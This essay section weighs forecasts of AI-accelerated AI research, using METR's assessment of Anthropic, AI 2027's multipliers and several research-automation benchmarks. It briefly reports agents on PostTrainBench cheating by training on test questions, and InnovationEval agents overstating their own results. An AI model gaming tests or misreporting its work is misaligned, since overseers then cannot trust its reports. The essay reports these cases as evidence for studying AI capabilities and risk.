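None of AI 2027's five authors appears to have replied to Lambert by name. The AI Futures Project's round-up of reactions to AI 2027 discusses Newman and several other critics but not Lambert, whose post may have appeared too late to be included. The round-up endorses Greenblatt's answer to Newman. The authors' comments on compute therefore respond to other people who raised the same objection.

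Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that smarter researchers use compute more efficiently. He points to the half of recent progress that came from better algorithms, but laboratories' chip supply was growing quickly at the same time, so this doesn't show how fast algorithms would have improved on a fixed supply.

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that the compute bottleneck would cut the gain from researchers working 30 times faster to 7x. In an informal Slack poll of six AI safety researchers, the median answer was that they would work at 60% of their current speed with a tenth of the compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% because frontier research needs more compute. Using the poll's lowest answer, 20%, would reduce the 7x to about 3x and cut the estimate for the superhuman researcher by more than half.

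They argue that better taste can make up for much of this. Greenblatt's answer to Newman is bolder. He guesses that the best employee of an AI company uses compute 10 times as well as the median one, so an AI two such steps above the best employee would use it 100 times as well as that employee. Kokotajlo and Lifland's own survey put the difference in taste at 3.25x, which gives about 10x for two steps. The round-up endorsed Greenblatt's argument, whose 100x figure is about ten times the one in the forecast.

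The AI Futures Model of December 2025 addresses the bottleneck more directly. It has three stages, in which AI automates coding, then research taste, and then improves itself without human researchers. Coding labour and experiment compute together determine how many experiments a laboratory can run, and research taste multiplies the value of each one. Lifland told AXRP that unlimited coding labour might speed research up by about 15x, after which chips and taste would limit further gains. The model's 90% interval for that ceiling runs from 2x to 201x, which covers both Lambert's scepticism and a very large acceleration from coding alone. A fivefold improvement in taste makes every unit of experiment compute five times as valuable, and gains from taste have no such ceiling until it approaches the limits of intelligence.

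Whether progress then explodes depends on two numbers. The first, β, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. To make software 10 times more efficient, a laboratory must multiply its accumulated research by 10^β. The second, m, measures how much this efficiency speeds up research. A tenfold gain improves the AI's taste, and therefore the rate of research, by a factor of 10^m.

Each doubling of efficiency therefore requires 2^β times as much new research as the one before, while research runs 2^m times faster, so the doubling takes 2^(β − m) times as long. If β is 1 and m is 0.8, each doubling takes about 15% longer than the last, and progress gradually slows. If m is 1.2, each takes about 13% less time, and progress keeps accelerating. These values are only illustrations, but they show that a small change in m can determine which outcome occurs. The complexity brake is in effect a claim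 that β is high, and Lambert's doubts about research intuition amount to a claim that m is low.

With Lifland's median settings, each doubling takes longer than the last if only taste improves. But the AI Futures Project reports that the doublings get faster in 38% of its simulations, and that 17% are at least as aggressive as the original forecast. Some runs go from the superhuman researcher to superintelligence in months. In others the acceleration dies out, and the laboratory has to wait for more chips. Lifland's own forecast is somewhat faster than the model's, partly because he thinks a company with vast amounts of AI labour could move into research that needs less compute.

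There is little direct evidence about m. Lifland told AXRP that almost nobody has publicly studied how quickly AI's research taste improves as models become more capable.

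## Has AI research sped up as either side expected?

Lambert and Greenblatt had no measurements to go on in April 2025, so they had to argue from guesses. By the most important measurement available by December 2026, Anthropic's recent progress was about twice as fast as before. That is close to what AI 2027 predicted for late 2026 and more than Lambert expected. The measurements are weaker evidence about the later steps of the forecast, in which AI chooses the research as well as carrying it out.

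### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* a week later. METR took no payment for the assessment. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people that held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

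The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score has grown 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1x to 2.9x. METR estimated "around twice" and said that 1.3x or 3x would not surprise it.

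In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that Anthropic's previous estimate was about 1.7x, and that the public models alone could fit a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. The newer, unreleased internal models make that explanation hard to defend.

When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell to 1.4x. METR offered two explanations. The index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, which would exaggerate the later growth and mean that the true figure is below 1.9x. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

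The scores also come from well-specified tasks, many of which the models have nearly mastered. Lambert's warning about benchmarks applies here, since he never disputed that AI would improve quickly at work with a clear score. Readers can't check the central judgement, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could speed up other developers.

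### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR guessed that AI help accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, though it thought other factors had contributed in late 2025. Its reasons for crediting AI are redacted, so outsiders have had to test the claim indirectly.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR's figure leaves out the chips used for experiments. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong reason to buy them more experiment compute as well. He uses a model of Greenblatt's:

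software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

If AI triples the labour and the company triples the compute to match, progress also triples, but the extra labour alone would have multiplied it by only 1.8. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration is below 50%. He infers the extra compute from the company's incentives, so his conclusion describes what probably happened. If he is right, his conclusion supports a moderate version of Lambert's remark that the gains come "from compute not ability".

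In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread that opened in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist offers a simpler explanation. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models trained with large amounts of reinforcement learning. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when the company may have got the same one-off gain. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* supports this account of 2024. It reports a 90% acceleration across the industry in April of that year, which roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models. Coding agents were then too weak to be the cause.

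A better training method would raise the rate of progress only once, while AI systems that keep improving their successors should make it rise again. One year of data is too little to tell the two explanations apart with much confidence.

### Why 8x the code is not 8x the progress

Anthropic has reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. This figure is much larger than METR's because merged code is much further from a finished model than what METR measured.

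If coding is half of a researcher's work and AI doesn't help with the other half, the Cobb-Douglas formula gives √8, or about 2.8x, the research output for 8x the code. By Greenblatt's formula, 2.8x the labour with unchanged compute gives 1.8x the algorithmic progress. Only this last figure is an AI R&D progress multiplier. If algorithms provide half of all progress, as AI 2027 assumes, capabilities improve 1.4 times as fast. If half of the new code is padding or has little value, they improve only 1.2 times as fast.

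To get from METR's result to a multiplier, the calculation has to run backwards. If algorithms normally provide a share a of progress, and AI makes overall progress S times as fast, then

multiplier = 1 + (S − 1) ÷ a

If algorithms normally account for half of overall progress, doubling overall progress requires a multiplier of 3 on algorithmic progress. The larger the algorithms' normal share, the smaller the required multiplier.

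Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, presents new evidence on that share in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He writes that better algorithms have dominated recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, and outsiders have typically overestimated its training compute. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. Its statistical analysis uses each model's training compute to separate the effects of algorithms and chips, so if the figures for recent models are too high, it attributes too much of the progress to chips.

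The table applies the formula to three readings of the evidence. The last column uses 80% as an example of what "dominated" might mean, since Kaplan gives no figure.

| Reading | Overall speed-up due to AI | Multiplier if algorithms provide 50% | Multiplier if algorithms provide 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x at Anthropic, 80% of the increase due to AI | 1.8x | 2.6x | 2x |
| 2x at Anthropic, 50% of the increase due to AI | 1.5x | 2x | 1.6x |
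| 1.4x across all developers, 80% of the increase due to AI | 1.3x | 1.6x | 1.4x |

In AI 2027, the multiplier is 1.5x in early 2026 and 3x in January 2027, when a new model, Agent-2, replaces one that could only double the pace. Mowshowitz says reality is several months ahead of the scenario. Of the figures in the table, only the 2.6x in the first row might put reality ahead. The others put it roughly on schedule or behind.

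Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that algorithms at Anthropic must be improving two to three times as fast as before. She assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, so AI would have to speed up researchers' labour by the square of that, or 4x to 9x. Easy discoveries also run out sooner when research goes faster, so she estimates about 10x today, as if each researcher had ten days to work for every day that passed. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12x, though people are poor judges of their own productivity. Cotra stresses that her figure is very uncertain, but it shows how a very large gain in labour can produce only a doubling of progress, much as Lambert expected.

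### A threshold met in advance

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra explains that the company meets it if it sees, or expects to see, capabilities advance twice as fast as their best sustained pace before AI contributed much, and if AI's automation of research is plausibly the cause.

In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version of the same document was less certain, giving a central estimate just below 2 and calling a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought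 those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Anthropic first wrote in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than what it had observed from current models. The announcement is therefore a forecast and adds little to METR's measurement. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thinks the progress METR has observed already meets the threshold.

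### Can AI do the research itself?

Both sides' views are compatible with AI speeding up research while people remain in charge. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers described "signs of life". Whether that changes soon depends on the abilities that Lambert expects to lag, and three tests provide evidence about them.

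The first, *TasteVal* (Sherburn 2026), measures part of research taste. A model receives a fixed research problem, designs an experiment, reads the result and designs the next one. A separate coding agent, the same for every model, implements the experiments so that coding skill doesn't affect the comparison. Each of the eight tasks allows 40 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip, or 120 hours of elapsed time. Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, and used their best attempt at each task as the human standard.

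Claude Opus 5.5 beat that standard, reaching the experts' scores with 2.3 times less compute (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37) and at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. Since December 2025 this compute advantage has doubled roughly every three months, compared with every 14 months before. Growth in the models' final scores has not sped up in the same way, and they are still doubling every 14.6 months. The two trends can differ because the last few points on a hard problem take a lot of compute, so a slightly better model may reach an expert's final score much sooner. The three-month figure therefore probably exaggerates how quickly the models' judgement is improving.

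*TasteVal* still challenges Lambert's expectation that people's understanding will remain the bottleneck. Learning from one experiment what to try next is a large part of research intuition, and a model now does it better than these experts. However, the test supplies the problem, so it doesn't measure whether a model can find a question worth asking.

Epoch AI's InnovationEval comes closer to that. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which agents had to invent a machine-learning technique that would match the gains from a recent paper they had never seen. That target method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents used thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time, and their best efforts achieved 15% of the method's improvement. The article's subtitle, "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise", is a warning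 against taking the agents' own reports at face value.

This comparison covers only one technique, and it is demanding because the human method is a published success. Many capable researchers with the same budget would also have failed to find one as good. But AI 2027's superhuman AI researcher would have to succeed at such tasks routinely, and these agents were far from doing so.

PostTrainBench, which Ben Rank and colleagues published in 2026, tests whether AI agents can do post-training, Lambert's specialty. An agent gets a small base model, one H100 and ten hours to post-train it. The best agent's models averaged 23.2% across the tests, while the original developers' post-trained versions averaged 51.1%. Agents could beat the developers on a single narrow goal. One raised Google's Gemma 3 4B to 89% on a test of calling software functions, compared with 67% for Google's own version. Some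 agents cheated, for example by training on the test questions. The agents date from early 2026 and had far less time and compute than a company would use, so the averages are weak evidence of what the best models could do now. The results fit Lambert's claim that improving one number is much easier than making a model good at many things at once.

OpenAI also published a report in 2026 on research acceleration inside the company. Owen and Bye cite it as part of the evidence that AI can already do several parts of AI research, such as software engineering, creating datasets and optimising a defined metric. They don't think these abilities are enough to run a research project from start to finish.

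### How both sides have moved

Lambert published his posts of September and October 2026 before METR's assessment came out. By then he had accepted that a tenfold speed-up in experiments was near, but not one in intuition. In October he added that models will be superhuman at engineering large GPU systems within a few years. He expects them to cut the cost of running AI near-exponentially, possibly faster than the recent trend. Good ideas would then become more valuable than good execution. He prefers to call this "parallelized, AI-assisted language modeling" instead of recursive self-improvement.

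Lambert also argues that some progress comes from using more compute, not from AI improving itself. A laboratory can make a large, fairly predictable advance on a measurable problem just by running thousands of agents on it. He doubts that companies can keep giving research the same share of their compute as the total grows, especially when they are preparing to go public.

Lambert has said that "foundational, imagination-based AI breakthroughs" would change his mind, and he admits that the laboratories may have seen such breakthroughs and not published them. The condition is reasonable, but he doesn't say how to tell whether a result meets it. He already regards mathematics as an exception because its results are easier to verify, so even a brilliant proof might not count. A new training method that an AI conceived without human direction would be a clearer case, and InnovationEval tests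 for roughly that.

He says his position is close to AI researcher Richard Ngo's. Ngo thinks believers in an imminent intelligence explosion will be "directionally correct" but factually wrong. He doesn't expect superintelligence within eight years, but he expects progress so fast that it will feel as though the believers were right.

The AI 2027 team first moved its forecasts later than the scenario and then partly back towards it. In February 2026 the AI Futures Project graded its predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted, and that most of the qualitative predictions were on track. At that pace, the superhuman coder would arrive about a year late, in early 2028. In April Kokotajlo moved his median date for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his earlier by a similar amount. Both expect the automation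 of all research to come later. Cotra wrote in November that a naive reading of METR's findings points to much shorter timelines than the AI 2027 team had projected.

Greenblatt, one of the forecast's defenders, expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. METR's central estimate is well above that, and also higher than the forecast's critics expected.

### Which predictions have held?

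Lambert's distinction between engineering and research has held up well. In April 2026 Anthropic described its own speed-up as "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment", and people still direct the most important work. His emphasis on compute has also held up. Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, while crediting algorithms with most of the recent progress.

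Lambert's claim that progress "will not be an obvious acceleration" now looks too cautious. Two years of progress in one year is an obvious acceleration, even if it might be partly due to ordinary causes, such as a better training method or more chips for experiments. He also seems to have underestimated how soon models would become good at choosing the next experiment.

AI 2027's early multipliers have done better than critics had reason to expect in 2025, when even its authors estimated that existing tools added little. Its authors also say its dates for coding look too early. The scenario has the superhuman coder arriving in March 2027, so there is still a little time left in which the original forecast could prove right.

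Nobody can yet test the multipliers of 25x and above, or Lambert's rejection of them. A straight line at twice the old slope would fit his prediction of gains that look "more linear than exponential", while a slope that keeps getting steeper would fit AI 2027. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the bottleneck analysis, which is the part most relevant to Lambert's case.
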